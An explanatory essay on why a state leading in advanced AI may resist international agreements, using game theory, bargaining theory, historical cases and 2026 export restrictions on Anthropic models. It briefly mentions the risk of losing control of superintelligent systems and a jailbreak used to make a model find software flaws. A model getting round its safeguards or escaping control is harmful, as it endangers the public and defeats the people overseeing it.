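# Information Advantages and State Resistance to International Agreements on Advanced AI

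## States, secrets and agreements on advanced AI: the basic terms

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the more capable ones that developers expect to build next. Companies in the United States and China build most of these systems, and both governments regard the technology as a source of economic and military power. International relations matters as much as computer science in judging whether these governments could agree to warn each other about accidents, or even to limit what anyone builds.

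An agreement on advanced AI could spare rival states some of the danger of a race and much of the expense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the competition may start a war, and people may lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. Loss of control would hurt the winner of the race as badly as the loser.

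Yet the leading state may decline an agreement. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. President Trump has since insisted that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, so far, set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A leader may be reluctant partly because it knows things that others do not. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leading state may fear that joint work will help its rival catch up or expose sensitive information.

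### Leaders, followers and what they know

The *leader* is the state whose developers have the most capable AI systems, currently the United States. The *follower* is the state closest behind, currently China, though the gap is hard to measure.

An *information asymmetry* exists when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not, as when a government that has read a developer's unpublished test results negotiates with one that has not. If nobody can tell whether next year's training run will produce a large jump in ability, both governments face the same uncertainty and there is no asymmetry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes two effects of asymmetric information, which can make parties with the same goal miscoordinate and can push parties with competing goals into conflict. The paper is about groups of AI agents, but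 the distinction also applies to states.

*Private information* is what a state knows about its own capability, costs or intentions that others cannot observe. For instance, a state that leads in AI may know that its newest unreleased model breaks down on long tasks. Private information distorts the bargain before states sign an agreement. *Hidden action* is something a state does that others cannot directly observe, such as running a small training programme in a military data centre after signing a pause. It undermines compliance with an agreement that states have already signed.

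Economists use *rent* for a gain above what a party would get if its advantage were shared or matched. A state whose companies alone sell the best programming system collects a rent, which would shrink once a rival sold an equally good one. An *information rent* is the part of a rent that exists only because others lack the information, so disclosure would remove it. For example, a leader earns an information rent from a training shortcut that the follower could copy within weeks of seeing it. A lead that rests on chips the follower cannot buy also yields a rent, but full disclosure would not remove it.

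### What a state can hide, and what it can find out

A state can hide how capable its AI systems are. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps observes that outsiders have no equivalent of a missile count for AI, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and frequently inaccurate, so even a leading state with better evidence than its rival may misjudge its own systems.

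A state can also hide how it made its AI systems: the algorithms, the training data and many small engineering choices. These secrets are more useful to a follower than a capability score, because it can copy a method, but it learns from a score mainly how worried to be. A state can also hide what it is doing now. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI look so alike that a government can easily disguise military development as civilian work.

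A separate advantage comes from using AI to learn other states' secrets. Kreps lists large-scale modelling of an adversary's intentions among the likely uses of AGI. A government might forecast how a rival's leaders would interpret a blockade, or where they would draw a red line. Kreps hopes that states will share such simulations so that they misread each other less, but concedes that one of them might prefer secrecy to gain an advantage in crisis modelling or deception. A leading state could let inspectors count its chips without losing this advantage, but a cap on the capability of its best systems would directly reduce it.

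### From incident warnings to a pause

*Coordination*, in the broad sense, covers any agreed adjustment of policy between states, whether light or very demanding. Bucknall and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for parties that pursue a common goal separately, as when ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed a joint statement in Seoul. They call it collaboration when parties do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise.

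| Form of coordination | What each state must do | What it exposes or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Tell the other side when a system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm | Some embarrassment, and a hint of what the system can do |
| Shared testing methods | Agree how to measure dangerous abilities, and perhaps test together | Knowledge of what it tests for and how well |
| Declarations of computing capacity | Report the size and location of large AI data centres | The scale of its programme, and possible targets for attack |
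| Capability limits | Keep its systems below an agreed level of ability | Part of the lead itself, and access for checks |
| A pause | Stop developing more capable systems for a time | Any further growth of the lead, and probably the closest checks |

Bucknall and colleagues note that tests of AI models for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities touch on national security secrets. A shared test of this kind may therefore reveal more than a count of chips. Kreps suggests that governments could track computing power and energy use without intrusive inspection.

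Light forms of agreement can suit a leading state well. Bucknall and colleagues cite a case from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, issued in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, is at the demanding end of the range. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

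No world authority could enforce any of these. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each hold a veto there. International courts generally hear a case only when the states concerned have accepted their jurisdiction, and most treaties let a party withdraw. Kreps considers a single AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must continue to find itself better off inside it than outside. Public promises help a little, since a government that breaks one loses credibility. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think no realistic commitment between states would outweigh a stake as large as survival.

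### Two games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a small game-theoretic model in which two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, which represents catastrophe, misuse or war.

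Take, for illustration, A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼. If both restrain themselves, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 6. A country that races alone expects 8 − c and leaves its rival 4 − c. If both race, each expects 6 − c. With a small shared danger, c = 1, the result is a *prisoner's dilemma*. (The first number in each cell belongs to State 1.)

| c = 1 | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
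|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 7 instead of 6 if the other holds back and 5 instead of 3 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. Critics of a pause usually have this situation in mind. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country alone would give China an enormous advantage.

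If the shared danger rises to c = 3 and nothing else changes, the game becomes an *assurance game*, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma and others call a stag hunt.

| c = 3 | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **State 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each state now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Both outcomes are stable, and mistrust may lead the states to the worse one, where both race. In the RAND model, the switch happens when c equals (½ − x)(A − B), which is the extra chance of winning from racing multiplied by the size of the prize. With these numbers, that is 2.

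Knowing the rival's choice has very different effects in the two games. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, it has no effect, because a state certain that its rival was holding back would still race, for a payoff of 7 instead of 6. It helps only when the game repeats, because a state that sees its rival speed up can then do the same, and the prospect of that response may keep both from racing. Abraham and colleagues analyze a repeated version and find that restraint lasts more easily when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of retaliation ends once a state reaches AGI, because there are no later rounds in which to retaliate.

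In the assurance game, such information can determine whether a state races. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 6p + 1(1 − p) and racing 5p + 3(1 − p), so a state should hold back if p exceeds two thirds. Verification can raise p. Katzke and Futerman stress that it changes only a state's confidence in its rival's restraint, not the payoffs. They also show why fear of the technology is not enough by itself to make a state hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would then go ahead, but would stop if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

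Information about the danger also determines which game the states think they are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if catastrophe is k times as bad as victory is good, racing against a restrained rival stops being attractive once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 10% for k = 9. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the danger alike. A leader with private evidence about its own systems may judge the danger differently from the follower, and the two governments can then be playing different games.

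Deciding whether to disclose is a separate game, which Kreps calls a genuine prisoner's dilemma. A state that opens its programme is at a disadvantage if the other does not. The states may therefore need transparency to reach the good outcome of the assurance game, but each may have a reason not to disclose.

Neither table distinguishes a leader from a follower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds this distinction. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors are from the Future of Life Institute. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, the formulas imply that the leader prefers a mutual pause once the harm from losing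 control reaches about 0.4 times the value of a safe victory. The follower prefers a pause only when that harm reaches about 2.8 times the value of a safe victory. The follower is thus the reluctant party here, and under some conditions the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing.

This result is surprising, and it depends on how the model defines a pause. Both states take every precaution, one of them still wins, and the leader keeps its 73%. The leader also reveals nothing by pausing, because Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs and doubt about who is ahead to later work. If a real leader refuses to pause, it must either think the danger is small or stand to lose something the model omits, possibly an information rent.

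### Three schools of thought

*Realists* hold that states, with no authority above them, must protect their own survival and therefore care about their power relative to other states. Defensive realists, whose view Katzke and Futerman adopt, expect states to seek security rather than dominance, so a state leading in AI might accept restraint if it could be sure that the state behind it would do the same.

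*Institutionalists* agree that states are self-interested and that nobody polices them, but argue that standing rules, regular meetings and monitoring bodies make cooperation easier by supplying information and giving states that cheat something to lose. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, using sensors of an agreed standard.

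The *rationalist theory of bargaining* holds that because conflict destroys value, some peaceful division should suit both sides better than fighting. According to the forum essay *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, a state with an 80% chance of victory should be able to get roughly 80% of what is at stake without a fight. When states fail to reach such a division, rationalists look for private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, or for a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself not to exploit a later advantage.

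## What a state gains from knowing more than its rivals

A state that leads in AI gains from what its systems can do, and also from what other states do not know about them. If the leader published its test results, its training methods, the software flaws its systems had found, and what it had learned about other governments overnight, the gains it lost would be information rents, and the rest would come from capability. An agreement that relies on declarations and inspections threatens these rents even if it lets the leader keep every system it has.

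### Five gains from a lead

*Exclusive commercial use* depends least on secrecy. When only one country's companies sell the most capable systems, customers pay more than they would under competition and foreign competitors lose sales. The government collects taxes and gains some leverage over countries that rely on the service. To find customers, the companies advertise what their systems can do, and knowing the test scores does not give a competitor the system. The only information rent is small and comes from unreleased models. A company that knows what it will launch in six months can sign contracts that its customers and suppliers would refuse if they knew too.

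*Secret training methods* combine both kinds of gain. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power, the follower has 60, and a secret method doubles what the leader can do with each unit. The leader then has the equivalent of 200 units to the follower's 60. If it publishes the method, the follower's 60 units become equivalent to 120. The leader's systems are as good as before, but its advantage shrinks from more than three to one to less than two to one. The lost part of the advantage was an information rent, and the rest comes from having more chips. While the method stays secret, the follower spends computing power and researchers' time on ideas that the leader already knows don't work. Even a partial leak helps the follower if it learns that a better method exists, because it then knows the search is worthwhile.

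*Undisclosed software vulnerabilities* are flaws that the maker of a program does not know about. A zero-day exploit uses such a flaw before the maker has had any time to fix it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet used four zero-day exploits to reach the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and delayed Iran by perhaps six months. The worm kept the control panel from showing that the centrifuges were changing speed, and it escaped detection for 17 months.

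A government's advantage from secretly knowing about a software flaw ends soon after the maker learns of the flaw, because a patch protects every computer that installs it. The government's stock of unpatched flaws is therefore an information rent. A system's skill at finding flaws is a capability, because the system remains good at finding them after its owner discloses those it has found. Iran was the victim of Stuxnet, but while a government keeps a flaw secret, anyone who runs the same software as a target is also at risk, often including the government's own citizens.

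*Better intelligence* benefits a state by disadvantaging the rival it observes, which acts on plans it believes to be private. If the intelligence comes from a broken code or a spy, disclosure usually ends the advantage quickly, because the rival changes the code or arrests the spy. The advantage may last longer if it comes from an AI system's forecasts based on public sources. A government that learned of the forecasts could try to mislead the forecaster, but it could not hide its budget debates or the movements of its ships.

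*Stronger bargaining* can depend entirely on what the follower believes. A follower that overestimates the leader will concede more than it needs to until it learns the truth.

| Gain | Who pays | What full disclosure removes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive commercial use | Customers and foreign competitors | Very little |
| Secret training methods | The follower, in wasted effort | The advantage from the method, but not from chips or staff |
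| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Targets, and others using the same software | Nearly everything, once users install the patches |
| Better intelligence | The state under observation | Most of it, if it depends on one secret source |
| Stronger bargaining | A follower that overestimates the leader | All of the excess concession |

### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

The bargaining gain depends on the follower staying misinformed, and it is not obvious why a rational follower would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates the rationalist theory of bargaining with two states that must divide $100. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

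More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b, both measured as fractions of the prize. Both states then prefer to settle if A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This *bargaining range* is as wide as the combined cost of fighting. The result requires that the states can divide the prize finely and that neither enjoys gambling.

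Disagreement about strength can eliminate the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. If each state in the $100 example is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division can give both of them that much. But Fearon does not think such disagreement is enough to explain war. A rational government knows that its rival has information it lacks, so it should distrust its own estimate. If the two pooled what they knew, their estimates would converge and they could find a settlement. An explanation of war therefore also has to account for why they do not pool it.

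His answer is that states want to avoid war but also want good terms, which gives them reasons to mislead. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions. A strong state may hide its strength so that its rival does not prepare for it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia could have said the same thing if it were bluffing. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

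In Fearon's model, an announcement that has no downside for the state making it does not change the other side's demands. Acts that do have a downside, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, are more informative because a less determined state would avoid them. Some also make war more likely.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, accepts these conditions as necessary for war but not as sufficient. Two crises with the same degree of uncertainty can end differently, so explaining why a particular war happened is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory is therefore better at identifying when bargaining is dangerous than at predicting how a given negotiation will end. Its second branch concerns the commitment problem, which can cause war even between fully informed states. *Will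 Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies both branches to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more serious.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 in an open conflict, whoever wins. The conflict could be a war or a long round of sanctions, sabotage and rival spending. The leader knows whether it is strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or only moderate, with a 0.6 chance. The follower does not know which, and makes one final offer.

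| | Leader is strong | Leader is moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected result from conflict | 80 − 10 = 70 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Follower's expected result from conflict | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Follower's result if it offers 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Follower's result if it offers 50 | 10, because the leader refuses | 50 |

A strong leader accepts nothing below 70, and a moderate one settles for 50. Let q be the probability that the follower assigns to "strong". An offer of 70 always gives the follower 30. An offer of 50 gives it 10q + 50(1 − q), or 50 − 40q, which is better than 30 only if q is below 0.5. So if q is 0.5 or more, the follower offers 70. (At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, and the example assumes that it chooses the safer offer.)

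A moderate leader then receives 70, although it would have accepted 50. The extra 20 is an information rent that comes entirely from the follower. Proof of the leader's real strength would remove it.

If q is below 0.5, the follower offers 50 and risks conflict. A moderate leader accepts, but a strong one refuses, and the conflict destroys 20 in total. Fearon describes the same trade-off for a state deciding how much territory to seize. Taking more land brings a larger gain if the rival gives way, but it also makes the rival more likely to fight.

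The benefit of learning the leader's type depends on what the follower believed before. Suppose q = 0.4 and this matches the real odds. The follower expects 34 if it remains ignorant and 42 if it learns the leader's type before making its offer. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding conflicts, and neither type of leader loses anything. If q = 0.6 instead, the follower expects 30 without this knowledge and 38 with it. The gain is again 8, but there was no conflict to prevent, so all of it comes from moderate leaders who can no longer pass as strong.

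A leading state therefore has the most to lose from transparency when its rivals think highly of its AI systems but the systems are weaker than they think. A government would be in this position if its best unreleased model had disappointed its developers.

### Why a strong state should want to disclose

When moderate leaders can profit by passing for strong ones, a strong leader has a reason to prove its strength if doing so brings a better settlement. In the example so far it does not, because the follower makes the only offer and a strong leader gets 70 whether it settles or fights. Suppose instead that once the follower has seen proof, the two split equally the 20 that conflict would have destroyed. A strong leader that proves its strength then gets 80, which is 10 more than it could get by staying silent.

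Once strong leaders routinely offer proof of their strength, the follower can infer that a silent leader is only moderate. The same reasoning applies to any number of types. If there is also a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning, the 0.8 leader discloses first, because it does not want the follower to treat it as average. The 0.7 leader is then the strongest of those still silent, so it discloses too. Only the weakest leader has no reason to disclose, and the follower can identify it by its silence. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. If a car dealer won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, for example, the buyer will assume the worst about the car.

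If unravelling worked perfectly between states, each would disclose its strength to avoid being taken for weaker than it is. Little private information about strength would remain, and no treaty would be needed to extract it. But unravelling requires proof that rivals can believe, and AI demonstrations are imperfect proof because a leading state can show a system completing a difficult task without showing how often it failed. Unravelling also requires that disclosure not harm the state that discloses, and revealing military secrets often does.

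Japan faced both obstacles in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan's estimate was better informed, because its intelligence service had studied Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia and few outsiders understood how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had done the same. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia defeat the plan.

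Suppose, in the worked example, that by proving its strength the leader also teaches the follower how to counter it, which lowers the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7. Conflict is now worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the follower. An agreement that splits the saved costs of conflict equally gives the leader 70, the same as it would have had by keeping quiet. If its chance of winning fell below 0.7, the leader would prefer to conceal its strength.

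Unravelling then stops, because strong leaders stay silent to protect their capabilities and the follower can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness. A moderate leader can keep its rent by staying silent too, since the follower can't tell it from a strong one. Refusals are therefore hard to interpret, because a leader that rejects inspection may be protecting either a real advantage or its rival's belief that it has one.

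### Concealing and revealing capabilities

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* studies how states in long peacetime rivalries choose whether to reveal or hide *clandestine capabilities*, which are military assets that work only while they remain secret. As the paper describes the problem, a state can impress a rival with such a capability only if the rival learns of it, but the rival may then find a countermeasure. Most earlier scholars concluded that states rarely have reason to reveal these capabilities.

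Green and Long qualify that conclusion. They find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could find a substitute for it and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it effectively. This suggests that a government would more readily reveal that its AI systems are good at finding software flaws than reveal a particular flaw it was relying on. The target could patch that flaw once it was revealed, but would still be exposed to others the systems might find. The number of advanced chips a country owns should also be fairly safe to reveal, since a rival could not quickly acquire as many.

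Some strategists think a state can also gain by revealing a capability. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can conceal a system to delay a rival's response, or reveal part of it so that the rival spends money on defences against something it does not fully understand. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, claims that the United States did this successfully late in the Cold War when it revealed the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft to the Soviet Union. Such disclosures do not produce unravelling, because a state that chooses what to show will show whatever misleads its rival most usefully.

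A rival may also copy what it sees instead of countering it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), part of an exchange about the article, discusses this danger. The danger is probably greater for AI than for a submarine or an aircraft, because a training method can fit in a short document and the rival already has the data centres to use it.

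### When to spend a secret

Even a state that intends to use a secret has to decide when. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) treats cracked codes, double agents and new weapons as versions of the same problem. Using any of them risks exposing it, so its owner must judge whether the present occasion is important enough or a better one will come. He illustrates the choice with a dice game. The values he reports fit a game in which a player who waits loses the number showing on the die, and a player who acts wins twice that number and stops.

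| Act on a roll of at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | $7.00 | $7.80 | $8.25 | $8.00 | $6.00 | −$3.00 |

A player does best by acting on a roll of three or higher. Acting on any roll often wastes the chance on a small prize, and the player who holds out for a six loses more by waiting than the six is worth.

A state's past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. If it saves its surprises for important occasions, its rivals will predict it correctly in a series of minor disputes and become overconfident just before a major one. Axelrod also observes that during a long peace, a state whose secret is likely to lose value each year has reason to use it for lesser purposes, such as influencing what a rival buys for its armed forces. He suggests that treaties can reduce the temptation to cheat if they proceed in stages with roughly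 equal stakes, so that no stage offers an unusually large reward for cheating.

Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to software vulnerabilities. They call the chance that a flaw remains usable for another year if its owner leaves it alone its *Persistence*, P. The chance that it remains usable after an attack is its *Stealth*, S. The owner acts whenever the stakes s reach a threshold T, and w measures how much a gain next year is worth compared with one today. With G(T) as the average gain when the owner does act, the value of the secret is

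V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes each year are set by a die roll from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the owner has a two-thirds chance of acting in any year and gains 4.5 on average when it acts, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the secret is worth about 5.8. No other threshold gives a higher value. Axelrod and Iliev then vary Persistence while keeping Stealth at half of Persistence. If the flaw is certain to survive a year of disuse, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher, and the secret is worth about 7.7. If the flaw has only a one in ten chance of surviving, the owner should use the secret at the first opportunity, and the secret is worth about 3.7.

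Persistence used to be high. Over three years, according to figures that Axelrod and Iliev cite, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Capable AI systems could lower persistence, because several countries could search the same code at once and find the same flaws. In the model, lower persistence makes a stock of secret flaws less valuable, so a leader gives up less by disclosing them for repair. But it also gives a leader that keeps them more reason to use them soon. A government that expected inspectors to discover its secrets might likewise decide to use some of them first.

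### The Washington Naval Conference

The best-known case of a state reading its rival's bargaining position during an arms control negotiation is the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in November 1921. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the major naval powers scrap many battleships and fix the remaining tonnage in a ratio of 10 for the United States, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan. The Japanese delegates asked for 7 instead of 6.

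Herbert Yardley's American codebreaking office, later famous as the Black Chamber, was reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They were to fall back to 10 to 6.5 if necessary, and as a last resort could accept 10 to 6 if they obtained a limit on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held firm, and in December Japan accepted 10 to 6. The final treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and the United States 525,000. At 10 to 7 Japan would have had 367,500 tons, enough for one and a half more battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

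In the worked example, the United States had learned the least that Japan would accept, and it gained an information rent at Japan's expense. American negotiators could also use the information with little risk of revealing that they had it. A refusal to compromise looks the same whether or not the negotiator has read the other side's messages, so Axelrod's problem of when to risk exposing a broken code hardly arose.

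The codebreaking's contribution is less certain. Hughes had publicly proposed 10 to 6 more than two weeks before the decisive cable, so at most the cable made him more confident in insisting on that ratio. Japan also had strong reasons of its own to accept. The navy was consuming close to a third of the national budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, believed that Japan could not win a building race against a country with far greater industry. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

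Most popular accounts of the episode go back to Yardley's 1931 memoir, and he had every reason to make his office look decisive. The book embarrassed the Japanese government, which tightened its codes. Disclosure ended the intelligence gain, but the treaty stayed in force for several more years. The information advantage also worked in favour of an agreement, because the United States could press for better terms without much fear that Japan would walk out. The United States might have been much less willing to sign if the treaty had required it to reveal its codebreaking.

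### AI capabilities withheld in 2026

In 2026, governments and companies restricted several AI capabilities, usually citing safety. In April, Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company said it did not intend to release the model generally (Mint, *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*), and gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The stated aim was "to secure the world's most critical software" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*).

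Mint notes that Mythos Preview drew sustained attention from Wall Street and government officials. In June the American government intervened directly, just after Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed, and its users were selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

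Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

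The restrictions were short-lived. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners.

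A restriction meant for safety should depend on who might cause harm and end when the danger has been reduced, while one meant to preserve a lead should depend on the user's country and last until rivals have caught up. Project Glasswing fits the safety explanation fairly well, because defenders who find and repair a flaw destroy its value as a secret weapon instead of hoarding it. The chosen partners do gain a commercial advantage, but this looks like a side effect.

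The evidence from the June directive is more mixed. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in this case to find software flaws. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, so a ban by nationality is a strange remedy. Gold also cites a source who said officials had discussed barring foreign nationals from work on such models while preparing an earlier executive order, although the idea never reached a draft. But export control law commonly distinguishes between citizens and foreigners, so the form of the ban may reflect the legal tool available.

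The way the ban ended favours the safety explanation, since no rival had caught up in 18 days. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. The article also mentions growing concern that military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia could misuse advanced models. That concern fits both the safety explanation and the one based on advantage, because keeping a dangerous tool from a rival's military also preserves an advantage over it. CNA quotes Lutnick crediting the review with strengthening "America's leadership in AI".

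Anthropic disputed the safety case for the ban. It said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, the ban did little to protect public safety or the American lead. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access, and the government's letter did not detail its concern, so outsiders could not check either account.

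These restrictions mostly kept foreign governments from using the models. Those governments still knew that the models existed and roughly what they could do. The information advantage came earlier, before release. A recent executive order, as Gold describes it, asks companies to give the American government access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Officials can use that time to test a model and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but they could also use it to learn which foreign systems are vulnerable. The Chinese government could not tell whether they had done so, and would have little reason to accept an American assurance that they had not.

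## When a leading state is better off refusing an agreement

A government that leads in AI has no reason to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than having none. Economists call this requirement the *participation condition*. In a simple version, the leading state accepts if

(1 − pA) × sA × Z − k ≥ (1 − pR) × sR × Z.

Z is the total benefits of advanced AI if no catastrophe happens, s is the leader's share of them, and p is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves every state with nothing. A marks values under an agreement, and R marks values in a race. The term k is what the leader loses when inspectors checking compliance also learn things it would rather keep secret.

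In an invented example, Z = 100, sR = 0.8 and k = 10. If the leader believes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and an agreement 10%, racing is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48. The agreement is worth 90 × sA − 10, which is more than 48 if sA is above about 0.64, so the leader would give up to about a fifth of its share to reduce the risk. If it believes instead that the risks are 5% and 2%, racing is worth 76 and the leader needs a share of about 0.88, so it would refuse even an agreement that let it keep its full 0.8.

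The follower must also prefer the agreement to a race. Suppose that it loses nothing by disclosure and assesses the danger as the leader does. It expects a fifth of the benefits in a race, and it will accept any division that leaves it better off than racing would.

| | Risk of 40% in a race, 10% under agreement | Risk of 5% in a race, 2% under agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing to the leader | 48 | 76 |
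| Smallest share the leader accepts | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Largest share the follower will leave to the leader | 0.87 | 0.81 |

With these numbers, the two governments can reach an agreement only if the leader is frightened of the danger. A frightened leader and a frightened follower could agree on any share for the leader from 0.64 to 0.87. If the follower is unworried, the range narrows to 0.64 to 0.81. An unworried leader demands more than either kind of follower would concede, though a frightened follower's limit of 0.87 is only just short of that demand.

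Beliefs about danger can therefore matter as much as the size of the lead. A leading state that expects only 56% of the benefits from a race but thinks the danger is small requires the same 0.64 as one that expects 80% and thinks the danger is large.

These beliefs also determine how much the leader's secrets matter to its decision. An agreement that leaves its share at 0.8 must cut the risk of catastrophe by 12.5 percentage points to make up for a disclosure loss of 10. The unworried leader expects a cut of 3 points, worth 2.4 to it, so it would sign if it lost only 2 from disclosure. The frightened leader expects a cut of 30 points, worth 24, so it would sign even if it lost 20.

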